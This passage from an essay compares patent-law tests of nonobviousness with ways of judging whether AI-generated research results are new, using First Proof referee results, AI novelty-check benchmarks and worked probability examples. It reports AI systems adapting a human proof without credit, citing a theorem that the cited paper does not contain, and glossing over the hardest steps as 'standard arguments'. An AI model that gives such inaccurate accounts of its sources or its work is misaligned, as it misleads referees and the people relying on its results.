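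Judges used commercial success most often, although Merges thought it among the weakest kinds of evidence. They much less often used the failure of others, which he ranked near the top, and after *KSR* it appeared in at most ten Federal Circuit opinions. This is probably because a patent owner has its own sales figures, while the records of a failed project belong to a competitor with no reason to share them.

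The table does not show how often the evidence changed a result. After *KSR*, district courts discussed unexpected results nearly twice as often but also found more patents obvious, so the extra discussion did not offset the stricter standard. A study by Jennifer Nock and Sreekar Gadde, summarised by Holte and Sichelman, suggests that appeals saved few patents. From mid-2007 to the end of 2009, the Federal Circuit reversed no lower-court findings of obviousness, whatever evidence the owner had.

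### The Patent Trial and Appeal Board

Patent owners usually lose some or all of the claims reviewed in final decisions at the Patent Trial and Appeal Board (PTAB). According to JD Supra's *Trial Statistics Trends at the PTAB* (2025), 387 petitions reached a final decision in the year to September 2025. The board cancelled every claim it reviewed in 250 of these, some claims in 75, and none in the other 62 (16%).

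These figures don't show the reasons for each outcome. Many of the 62 may have survived because the challenger's prior art was weak, so 62 is a generous upper limit on complete victories due to secondary considerations. Lawyers report such victories one at a time, as news. *In Search of Objective Evidence Success at PTAB* (Irving and Lewis, 2016) found a handful in nearly four years of decisions. In December 2025, Banner Witcoff's *PTAB Highlights* announced another with the words "they do exist!" The board had relied on commercial success and copying to uphold claims belonging to Ouraring, a smart ring maker, against a challenge by Samsung.

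The clearest example of secondary considerations saving a patent is *IntriPlex v. Saint-Gobain*, which Irving and Lewis describe. The board found that the prior art, the invention's differences from it and the level of skill all pointed towards obviousness, but that commercial success alone outweighed them. In *Phigenix v. Immunogen*, the owner succeeded partly because one claim named the antibody, linker and toxin in its drug Kadcyla, which made the nexus between the evidence and the claim easy to see. The evidence in *Lupin v. Vertex* concerned one HIV drug, fosamprenavir, so it protected two claims to specific salts but not the broader claims.

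Patent owners can also win before a trial begins. In *Omron v. MD/Totco* (2013), the Patent Office had accepted evidence of commercial success in an earlier re-examination. The challenger asserted that such evidence could not overcome its strong case. Law360's *Overlooked PTAB Cases Raising Nonobviousness Evidence* reports that the board refused to open the obviousness challenges because the challenger had not addressed the evidence itself.

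### Weak evidence or an unreceptive tribunal

One explanation for this record is that most of the evidence is weak. Irving and Lewis found that owners usually lost for lack of a nexus, and some offered only a lawyer's assertion that the product had sold well, with no evidence to support it. The cases are also a biased sample. The board opens a review only if the challenger has a reasonable chance of winning, and it turned away 644 petitions in the year to September 2025. The patents it reviews are those with the strongest prior art against them, and saving many of them would take unusually strong circumstantial evidence.

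The other explanation is that tribunals undervalue the evidence. The Federal Circuit's ruling on patent licences in *Ancora Technologies, Inc. v. Roku, Inc* (2025) is one example. But a day later, in *Xerox Corp. v. X Corp* (2025), the same court upheld the board despite Xerox's challenge to its treatment of objective evidence.

The appeals court itself has been inconsistent. Durie and Lemley (2008) observe in *A Realistic Approach to the Obviousness of Inventions* that the court calls secondary considerations a mandatory part of the inquiry but dismisses them when the prior art looks strong enough. In a 2000 case, it excused a trial judge for not considering such evidence at all. But in 2024 it refused to excuse a faulty jury instruction on the subject, because it could not say that a proper instruction "would have made no difference". On Patently-O's reading of the opinion, the error might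 have been harmless if the prior art had been overwhelming.

The two explanations overlap because the board's rules help make the evidence weak. Finnegan advises patent owners to build a strong written record because discovery, the process of getting evidence from the other side, is limited there mainly to questioning witnesses who have given written statements. An owner who suspects that a rival tried and failed will struggle to get the rival's files. The tight schedule also leaves little time to dispute why customers bought something.

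If the board does give the evidence less weight, that could be sensible, provided its technically trained judges are less prone to hindsight bias. Mandel, in *A Nonobvious Comparison*, compared decisions at the Patent Office and in the courts. He found some support for the idea that trained judges are slightly less prone to this bias, but none for the idea that they are better at taking the viewpoint of a person of ordinary skill.

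### Four views on reform

Darrow's *Secondary Considerations* blames the inconsistent use of secondary considerations on the lack of a method. He found that authorities counted anywhere from seven to "a couple of dozen" of them. Some judges give each one its own subsection, while the Supreme Court gave them one sentence in *KSR*. Darrow cites a count by Mandel in which only 41 of 93 obviousness opinions included such evidence. He wants a framework like copyright law's four statutory factors for fair use or the eight factors trademark courts use for infringement, so that patent owners do not forget evidence and judges do not skip it. He also argues that the evidence bears on whether an invention deserves a patent at all, not just on whether it was obvious.

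A checklist would make decisions more uniform but would not determine how to weigh three weak items against one strong piece of prior art. It could even encourage patent owners to submit evidence for every item, as Manufacturing Resources International did with its six kinds of evidence about outdoor screens.

Karshtedt thinks the label "secondary" is the problem, because courts discount or inflate evidence according to how they categorize it. For example, courts used to list teaching away among the secondary considerations, but since *KSR* they have generally treated it as part of the main comparison with the prior art. The same document can therefore carry more weight now. He proposes sorting evidence by when and why it arose, which would at least separate sales figures from failed attempts.

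Durie and Lemley object that the imaginary practitioner "could not exist". They would ask instead what real scientists and the market knew and believed. This would give more weight to evidence of actual behaviour, and they expect it to favour patent owners in some respects, because real people miss papers. In science, their approach would help judge whether a result was hard to reach, but not whether it was new. For example, the later proof of Problem 333 was not new, even though Erdős's own solution had been overlooked.

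Critics say patent owners can manufacture secondary considerations. *Profits as Commercial Success*, a note in the Yale Law Journal, criticises courts for treating revenue as what motivates businesses. An owner can increase revenue by cutting prices, even while losing money. Owners can also arrange cheap licences and solicit praise. Samuel Oddi, quoted by Holte and Sichelman, sees little value in secondary considerations for telling which inventions needed the incentive of a patent. These criticisms apply mostly to evidence that arises after the invention, since an owner cannot arrange for a competitor to have failed years earlier.

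### Europe and England

The European Patent Office treats secondary considerations as auxiliary evidence. Its appeal boards usually identify the closest prior art, state the technical problem the invention solves relative to it, and ask whether a skilled person would have arrived at the invention, not merely whether they could have. Long-felt need and similar signs matter mainly when this analysis leaves the answer in doubt.

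The method resembles the one that worked in Mandel's experiments, since it starts from the earlier work and the problem. But the board already knows the invention when it formulates the problem, so hindsight can affect the formulation. A problem phrased as "how to make a lure taste salty" already contains part of the answer.

English judges rely on expert witnesses first. In *Mölnlycke v. Procter & Gamble* (1994), the Court of Appeal warned that secondary evidence "must be kept firmly in its place", because there can be so much of it that it obscures the main question. Such evidence still helped decide *Haberman v. Jackel* (1999), which concerned a patent on a child's cup with a valve that stopped it leaking. The judge called the step small and simple, but upheld the patent because many people in the trade could have taken it at any time in the previous ten years and had not.

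England and the European Patent Office may need this evidence less than the United States does, because specialist judges hear most English patent cases without a jury and the European boards include technically qualified members. However, Mandel's comparison only slightly supports the idea that such expertise reduces hindsight bias.

### Why nobody can measure the error rate

Researchers measure how often a medical test is wrong by comparing it with a better test, but no better test exists for obviousness. A court's decision is the only official answer, so checking courts against their own decisions would be circular. Lunney and Johnson make the same point about Mandel's work. Bias is the distance from the true value, and nobody knows whether the true figure for the baseball is nearer 24% or 76%.

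Disagreement between judges gives a minimum for their average error rate. Suppose two tribunals decide the same patents under the same standard and disagree about a share *d* of them. If each patent has one right answer, exactly one tribunal is wrong in every disagreement, so their average error rate is at least *d*/2. If they disagree about 30% of the patents, for example, that rate is at least 15%. Disagreement does not give a maximum, because both tribunals may be wrong where they agree, and a shared hindsight bias would push them toward the same errors.

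The known disagreements about obviousness are large. In both the baseball case and the lure case, the trial judge and one appeal judge thought the invention obvious and the other two appeal judges did not, so half the judges in each case were wrong. Mandel found that similarly placed decision-makers differed at a "strikingly high rate", although some of the difference between the board and the courts comes from their different burdens of proof.

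The law also changed faster than the inventions did. Holte and Sichelman found that the share of Federal Circuit decisions finding obviousness, averaged over 20 decisions at a time, rose from a little over 20% in mid-2006, when the Supreme Court agreed to hear *KSR*, to about 78% a year later. Mojibi, in *An Empirical Study of the Effect of KSR v. Teleflex*, also found that the court invalidated more patents while *KSR* was pending. Patents cannot have become that much worse in a year, though the cases may have differed. As Lunney and Johnson argue, the socially best answer for a given invention cannot depend on whether a court ruled before or after *KSR*.

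Outcomes cannot measure the accuracy of decisions, because the parties choose which disputes to litigate. The failure rate in district courts fell for a while after 2009, and Holte and Sichelman suggest one reason may be that owners saw how often patents were failing and sued only on their stronger ones. Mandel's *The Non-Obvious Problem* concludes that the nonobviousness standard is both too high and too low. If so, secondary considerations could improve some decisions and worsen others without changing the overall failure rate.

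### Powers that scientific critics lack

Courts have ways to test this evidence, even if it is imperfect. The judges in the cyclobenzaprine case had testimony from a former ALZA vice-president, and Samsung, accused of copying an outdoor display, responded with testimony about its own design work. Each side can cross-examine the other's witnesses and has enough money at stake to look for mistakes.

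Tribunals can also punish concealment. In *Spectrum Solutions v. Longhorn*, described in Sterne Kessler's *PTAB Year in Review* (2025), the Patent Trial and Appeal Board sanctioned a patent owner for deliberately concealing evidence that mattered to patentability. Patent Office director Kathi Vidal reviewed the order on her own initiative and modified part of it in July 2024.

Peer review is a partial substitute for litigation. Referees can ask for more data and recommend rejection, but they cannot order an author to hand over laboratory notebooks or prompts, and they seldom learn what an author leaves out. A company can avoid referees altogether by announcing a result on its own website. Referees also miss problems. The A-Lab's paper passed peer review, but Palgrave was criticising its analysis within days of publication.

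Released data can replace documents that a court would compel, if the claimant releases enough. For example, Leeman and colleagues used the A-Lab's structure files to identify its magnesium–nickel sample as a known mixture. But the claimant chooses what to release. Mestre can ask Anthropic whether his private drafts reached its models, while a court could order the company to produce its training records and could question the people who built the dataset.

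Public criticism is much faster than a lawsuit. A user of Bloom's site found the old solution to Problem 333 within hours. But critics cannot force anyone to respond, and they get little reward for checking. Dozens of them examine a famous claim, while a claim about an obscure crystal may attract none. Rival AI companies are the closest to an opponent with money at stake, and Demis Hassabis was quick to criticise OpenAI's announcement about the Erdős problems. However, a company may hold back from attacking methods it also uses.

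Science has some advantages over litigation. In the year to September 2025, 368 of the 1,470 petitions that ended at the board were settled, which can leave obviousness undecided. A scientific critic's published objection stays available even if the critic loses interest. Anyone with a computer can recheck a Lean proof, and another laboratory can repeat a synthesis, but nobody can rerun the history of an invention.

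These advantages are most useful for judging whether a result is correct and whether somebody had already published it. They help much less in judging how the result came about, for which a referee usually has only the claimant's unsworn word.

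## Weighing one claim: refereeing, literature checks and combined evidence

Judges rely on an invention's history partly because they cannot follow the technical record, but specialists can follow it, so a referee might read an AI system's result and say whether its ideas are new. Software can also search the literature for the same ideas. Both methods are more direct than counting years and failed attempts, and several groups tested them in 2025 and 2026.

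### Thirty referees and 39 solutions

First Proof, which sets AI systems research problems with unpublished solutions, held its first round in February 2026 without formal grading. According to Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences, the organisers found some answers nearly impossible to check and could not always tell the AI's work from its users' guidance. OpenAI explains in *First Proof submissions* that for some problems it presented the best of a few attempts, chosen by human judgment.

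*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes a much stricter procedure for the second batch. The organisers ran all four systems themselves. One was OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro. The other three were harnesses, programs that call public models many times and check the results. ProofCouncil came from a team based mainly in Zurich, and the other two came from the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) and Princeton. Each system had 24 hours and one attempt at ten problems. Server errors kept ProofCouncil from answering one, which left 39 submissions.

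Thirty specialists refereed the submissions, with two or three reading each one. They knew the systems only by animal names such as Ocelot and Badger. The editors gave each submission one of four grades: five were essentially flawless, twelve needed minor revisions, three needed major revisions and nineteen were rejected. The top two grades counted as passes, and seven of the ten problems had at least one passing submission.

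The organisers also asked the referees whether each solution contained new ideas or only standard techniques. But correctness carried the most weight, and a comprehensible, correct solution could not be graded below "minor revisions" however bad its citations. A passing grade therefore shows that a proof is right or nearly right. The evidence about novelty is in the referees' comments, which can be compared with what each problem's contributors wrote before the test.

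| Problem | Passes | Contributors' estimate beforehand | Referees on the passing solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, computability | 3 | Took several days | Close to the human solution or to published work that two of the three failed to credit |
| 2, geometry | 3 | Quick for someone who knows a published proof, perhaps years otherwise | Adapted that proof, mostly without credit |
| 3, probability | 1 | "A nice note" rather than a breakthrough | A new family of cases, but missed the contributors' main idea |
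| 5, random equations | 1 | Took 4–5 weeks and the right mix of people | A new route with a stronger intermediate result |
| 6, lattices | 2 | Took 4–5 months of serious effort | Both correct, one along the same lines as the human proof |
| 7, topology | 4 | Took a few hours | Similar counterexamples, one with a stronger conclusion |
| 9, combinatorics | 3 | Short once you know a trick | Three answers, all different from the human one |

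Problem 2 shows that a pass is weak evidence of novelty. Richard Schwartz of Brown University recently proved an old conjecture about how short a paper Möbius band can be. For First Proof he restated the problem for a different kind of map, so that no system could just quote his theorem. Three systems solved it by translating his proof. ProofCouncil's version kept his terminology and even his labels without citing him, and one of the reviewers found it "pretty shocking" that the UCLA system's bibliography omitted his paper. Abouzaid and colleagues write that a human who did this would have been accused of plagiarism. In patent terms the solutions are novel, because Schwartz's paper does not contain the restated result. They also look obvious, because the person of ordinary skill knows his paper, and Schwartz estimates that a good graduate student who knew it could solve the problem fairly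 quickly.

Problem 5 is the best evidence of a new idea. The problem is whether a randomly disturbed heat equation, with an extra push wherever the solution equals zero, can have more than one long-run equilibrium. The contributors had explained beforehand why the classical methods failed, and a 2011 paper had described one of them as apparently out of reach. ProofCouncil used a known lemma in a way the contributors had not, and all three referees rated the proof essentially flawless. As with Adams's battery, the ingredients were known, but specialists had reasons to doubt that they would work together.

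Human effort was a poor guide to how hard a problem was for the systems. Problem 6 had taken its contributors months, and ChatGPT solved it for $11. Problem 4, in geometry, had taken Larry Guth about two weeks at a third of his working time, and no system made substantial progress on it. These results are a reason not to read too much into human failures, since a problem may be hard for people for reasons that don't affect a model, and vice versa.

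Referees also disagree. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) used the First Proof reports to build a test for proof-checking software. It dropped one error-ridden system and kept only the solutions on which the referees agreed, which left 16 of about 30. The referees were mostly judging correctness, which should be easier to agree on than novelty.

AI-written proofs also make novelty harder to judge. Tao points out that human authors usually leave traces of difficulty, such as an apologetic remark or an unusually careful lemma, which show a reader where to slow down. A polished AI proof can present routine and difficult steps as equally easy. Worse, the First Proof referees often found routine steps worked out in meticulous detail and the hardest ones dismissed as "standard arguments".

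In the third batch, in October, referees scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately but still did not score novelty (First Proof, *Third Batch*, 2026). A wrong solution could score below zero and a blank one scored zero, so leaving a problem blank could be better than submitting a wrong solution. First Proof (2026) reports that ProofCouncil solved nine of the ten new problems and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved seven. The referees found adequate citations in only seven of ProofCouncil's solutions and four of Astra's. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) cautions against pooling these results with those of the second batch, since both the problems and the scoring had changed.

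### Looking for the source

First Proof's referees could compare each AI solution with a human one. Readers of AI-written research proposals must rely on their memory of the literature, and what they notice depends on their instructions. In an earlier study by Si and colleagues, experts who read a mixture of AI-written and human proposals rated the AI-written ones as more novel.

Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, told 13 experts to assume plagiarism and look for the source. The experts read 50 AI-written documents on language technology. Thirty-six were new proposals that Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote using Si and colleagues' method, and the other 14 were showcase examples published by earlier projects. On a five-point scale, 5 meant the method matched one or two earlier papers point for point, and 4 meant much of it came from two or three papers without credit.

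The experts gave 18 documents (36%) a 4 or a 5. Gupta and Pruthi then wrote to the source papers' authors, who confirmed 12 of the cases (24%), seven of which had scored a 5. They could not reach some of the other authors. The experts called only two of the 50 documents completely original. The system's built-in plagiarism check had removed about 1% of its proposals.

Unlike the substitution test for crystals, the study has no human baseline, because the experts did not check any human proposals for borrowing in the same way. The authors who confirmed the borrowing had some interest in finding their own ideas in the model's proposals, and the model dates from 2024. The study makes a stronger case for its method, because asking experts to name the closest earlier paper produced specific claims that others could check, whereas a novelty rating is only an impression.

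### Automated novelty checks

Systems that run whole research projects, often called AI scientists, usually check their own ideas for novelty before spending computing on them. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?*, tested seven existing checks and a new one, ClaimNov, on 1,060 proposals in AI research. The proposals came in four sets:

- 400 disguised papers. The researchers took 100 conference papers that appeared after March 2026 and had a model reword each in four ways, from a change of voice to a complete reframing. A check should reject the disguise if the original is in its pool of earlier work, and accept it if the original is missing.
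- 400 ideas that researchers later published, at least in part. A check should accept these.
- 160 proposals based on papers in which a reviewer had said that a particular contribution was already known.
- 100 new ideas into which a model had inserted one contribution from an earlier paper.

Only the second set was compared with later publications. One model generated 3,000 ideas from the abstracts of 30 papers. Another model then searched for each idea's contributions in the earlier literature and in papers that appeared after March 2026. An idea qualified if at least one of its contributions appeared in the later papers and none appeared in the earlier literature.

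The table gives results for six of the checks. The researchers left out 20 disguises whose pools contained no other papers.

| Check | Disguised papers rejected, of 380 | Rejected even with the original removed | Later-published ideas rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Si and colleagues | 380 | 359 | 96% |
| AI Scientist (first version) | 380 | 91 | 52% |
| OpenNovelty-style | 379 | 38 | 11.5% |
| CoI-Agent | 368 | 31 | 3.8% |
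| ClaimNov | 367 | 18 | 1.5% |
| ARC | 85 | 0 | 0% |

The check from Si and colleagues caught every copy, but only by rejecting almost everything. ARC, which compares wording, rejected no good ideas because it rejected very little. A check's catch rate is useful only alongside its false-alarm rate. CoI-Agent and ClaimNov did well on both, and the difference between them could be due to chance once related proposals are grouped.

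ClaimNov judges a proposal contribution by contribution:

1. A language model extracts between one and four contributions and labels each as a problem, a method, a resource or a result.
2. A search finds the most similar contributions of the same kind in earlier papers.
3. The model rates how fully each earlier contribution covers the new one, from 1 (unrelated) to 5 (complete). The ratings become numbers *e* between 0 and 1.
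4. The program ranks these from highest to lowest and combines them into a coverage score, (*e*₁ + *e*₂/2 + *e*₃/4 + …) / (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …).
5. A stronger model reads the full list of matches and sources and decides whether to reject the proposal.

On its own, the formula departs from patent law. If one earlier paper covers a contribution completely and nine others are unrelated, the coverage is 1/1.998, or about 0.5, so the contribution looks half new. A patent examiner would say it was not new at all, because one complete match is enough. The last step largely fixes this, since the stronger model can detect the complete match. Without that step, ClaimNov caught 349 disguised papers instead of 367.

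A rule that rejected a proposal whenever any central contribution seemed covered caught all 380 copies, but it also rejected 57% of the later-published ideas. Patent examiners avoid this problem by rejecting one claim and allowing others. ClaimNov came closer to that practice, accepting 91 of the 100 new ideas with an inserted contribution, while CoI-Agent accepted 76.

It was much worse at identifying the source. It ranked the inserted paper first in only 25 of those 100 cases, while a simple keyword search on the whole proposal did so in 74. In the 160 disputed cases, each pool held 20 papers, including the one the reviewer had named. ClaimNov ranked that paper first 21% of the time. The best rate for any check was 47%, and that check rejected about 80% of the proposals.

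Real literature searches are harder than this test, because the right paper was always in a short list. The ideas and disguises also came from the same model that gave the final verdicts. If a model can produce an idea from one abstract and researchers publish part of it within months, the idea was new, but the coincidence looks like what patent law calls simultaneous invention. Accepting the idea as new was correct, but that doesn't show whether it was obvious.

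Models are poor at scoring novelty. *Think-Probe-Respond* (Schopf, Schreieder and Aizawa, 2026) tested six leading models on ideas that experts had rated for novelty from 1 to 5. The models' explanations covered roughly 60–80% of the experts' points, but their scores clustered at 3 and 4, and they almost never identified the least or most novel ideas. *AI for Auto-Research* (Kong, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a survey of developments through June 2026, also concludes that even the best models fail to judge novelty reliably. These tools are better used to list the closest papers for a specialist to read.

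### Combining the evidence

Suppose a result is correct and a careful search has found no earlier version. How likely is it that the result needed a new idea? The numbers in this example are illustrative, because nobody has measured them for any real problem.

In the earlier case of independent failures, the starting odds that a new idea was needed were 1 to 4, and each attempt had a 20% chance of finding a routine solution if one existed. One failure multiplies the odds by 1.25, five by 3.1 and twenty by 87, which raises the chance that a new idea was needed to 24%, 43% and 96% respectively.

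The answer depends heavily on the starting probability. Someone who began at 5% would reach only 14% after five failures and 82% after twenty. It also depends on the failures being independent, since a one in ten chance that everyone shared a mistaken assumption would lower the 96% to 69%.

It is tempting to add long-felt need as a separate item. Suppose a referee gives it a weight of 3.1, the same as the five failures, and multiplies again. The chance rises from 43% to 70%. But need is evidence of difficulty only because it makes people try, and the five failures already record that they tried. The correct weight for the need is

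P(need | failures, new idea needed) / P(need | failures, routine solution),

which is about 1 if the need tells the referee nothing beyond those five attempts. The chance then stays at 43%. If the need makes it likely that two more people tried and failed without publishing, the total is seven failures and the chance is 54%. The court in the cyclobenzaprine case used ALZA's one failed product for both purposes, and anyone who multiplies the two is making the same mistake in numbers. Surprise can overlap as well, since experts may have expected a problem to be hard because they knew how many people had failed.

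A referee's opinion can go into the same calculation. Suppose a specialist who has read the proof calls it routine 80% of the time when it is routine and, because of hindsight, 60% of the time when it needed a new idea. The verdict "routine" then has a weight of 0.6/0.8, or 0.75, and lowers the probability that the proof needed a new idea from 43% to 36%. If referees wrote down how they would attack the problem before seeing the proof, the 60% might drop to 20%, and the same verdict would lower the probability from 43% to 16%.

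The literature check works differently, because it can cancel everything else. If *k* is the chance that somebody had already published the result, the chance that it is both new and the product of a new idea is

(1 − *k*) × (chance that a new idea was needed).

If *k* starts at 30% and a search that would find an existing solution nine times out of ten finds nothing, *k* falls to about 4%, and the 96% after twenty failures becomes 92%. If the search does find the solution, *k* is 1 and the product is zero, however many attempts failed. This happened with OpenAI's claim about the ten Erdős problems, so the problems' age was no evidence that the solutions were new.

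### Seven questions in order

The questions should therefore be asked in a fixed order, starting with those that can end the inquiry. Here they are for one of the A-Lab's compounds and for OpenAI's counterexample to the unit distance conjecture.

| Question | "The A-Lab's Mg₃NiO₄ is a new compound" | "An OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture" |
|---|---|---|
| Is it correct? | Only in part: the sample has the right composition but lacks the X-ray peaks of the predicted ordered crystal | Yes: outside mathematicians checked the proof and shortened it |
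| Was it already known? | Yes: chemists had studied mixtures of the two oxides for years | No, though the number theory it uses dates from the 1960s |
| Was it routine? | Yes: the two oxides mix in all proportions | Probably not: the natural generalisation of Erdős's grid gains nothing |
| Was it needed? | No recorded need | Yes: a famous question since 1946, with a prize |
| Had others attempted it? | No recorded failures | Yes, but most were trying to prove the conjecture |
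| Was it surprising? | No: the sample fits the known series | Yes, according to specialists' comments after the event |
| Can the AI system take the credit? | For making the sample, largely yes | For the proof, probably, but with little evidence about attempts and prompts |

The inquiry into Mg₃NiO₄ could have stopped at the second row, but the narrower claim that the compound was new to the A-Lab's own system would need different answers.

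For the unit distance result, the middle rows provide most of the evidence, but they overlap. The belief that the conjecture was true makes the counterexample more surprising, but it also explains why so few people looked for one, so a referee should not give full weight to both the long list of failures and the surprise. The last row is the weakest. Adamczewski and Bloom include this result among recent AI successes for which outsiders do not know how many problems were tried or how much people guided the AI.

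Even the first question needs some human judgment when a proof is in Lean. As SiliconANGLE (2026) notes about OpenAI's August results, a mathematician still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the open problem.

### What a claimant would need to disclose

Most of the uncertainty in the table comes from facts that the claimant knows and the referee does not. Five kinds of disclosure would remove much of it.

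- **All attempts.** Adamczewski and Bloom call announced solutions "a numerator without a denominator". Their own report gives both. GPT-6 Astra solved Problem 74 in all six of its attempts and the Erdős–Sós conjecture in one of three. On 56 other problems it made 172 completed attempts and solved none. These counts separate what the model does reliably from what it did once.
- **Cost.** The benchmark first charged Astra at another model's prices, because OpenAI had not yet published its own. At the real prices, one solution had cost $405, over the $300 limit, so Adamczewski and Bloom removed it from the score. They could do so because they had kept the token counts. In First Proof's third batch, Astra alone cost $36 and ProofCouncil, which uses it, cost $1,888 for two more correct answers.
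- **Prompts.** The disclosure should include every human message, with its date, and any choice people made between the system's answers. OpenAI's prompt for the second batch is short and contains no mathematics beyond the problem itself, so nobody can suspect that it held a hint.
- **The literature search.** Referees need to know which databases people searched, when, and what the closest results were. They also need to know what the system itself could look up. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that three of the five systems in the third batch had web search switched on. Someone must open the sources too. On Problem 4 of the second batch, ChatGPT cited a theorem that was essentially the answer and attributed it to one of Guth's papers, which contains no such theorem.
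- **Prior forecasts.** First Proof's contributors wrote down how new and how hard their solutions were before any system was graded. Sam Payne and Jidong Wang went further on Problem 8. They gave an advanced AI system a 60–70% chance of finding the right construction and a 40–50% chance of verifying it properly. No system passed, which at those odds is unremarkable, and a success would have been only a mild surprise.

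A claimant can release the prompts, the costs and the search record after the system has run. The list of problems and the forecasts are much weaker evidence unless someone outside the team has a copy dated before the run, because both are easy to change once the answer is known.
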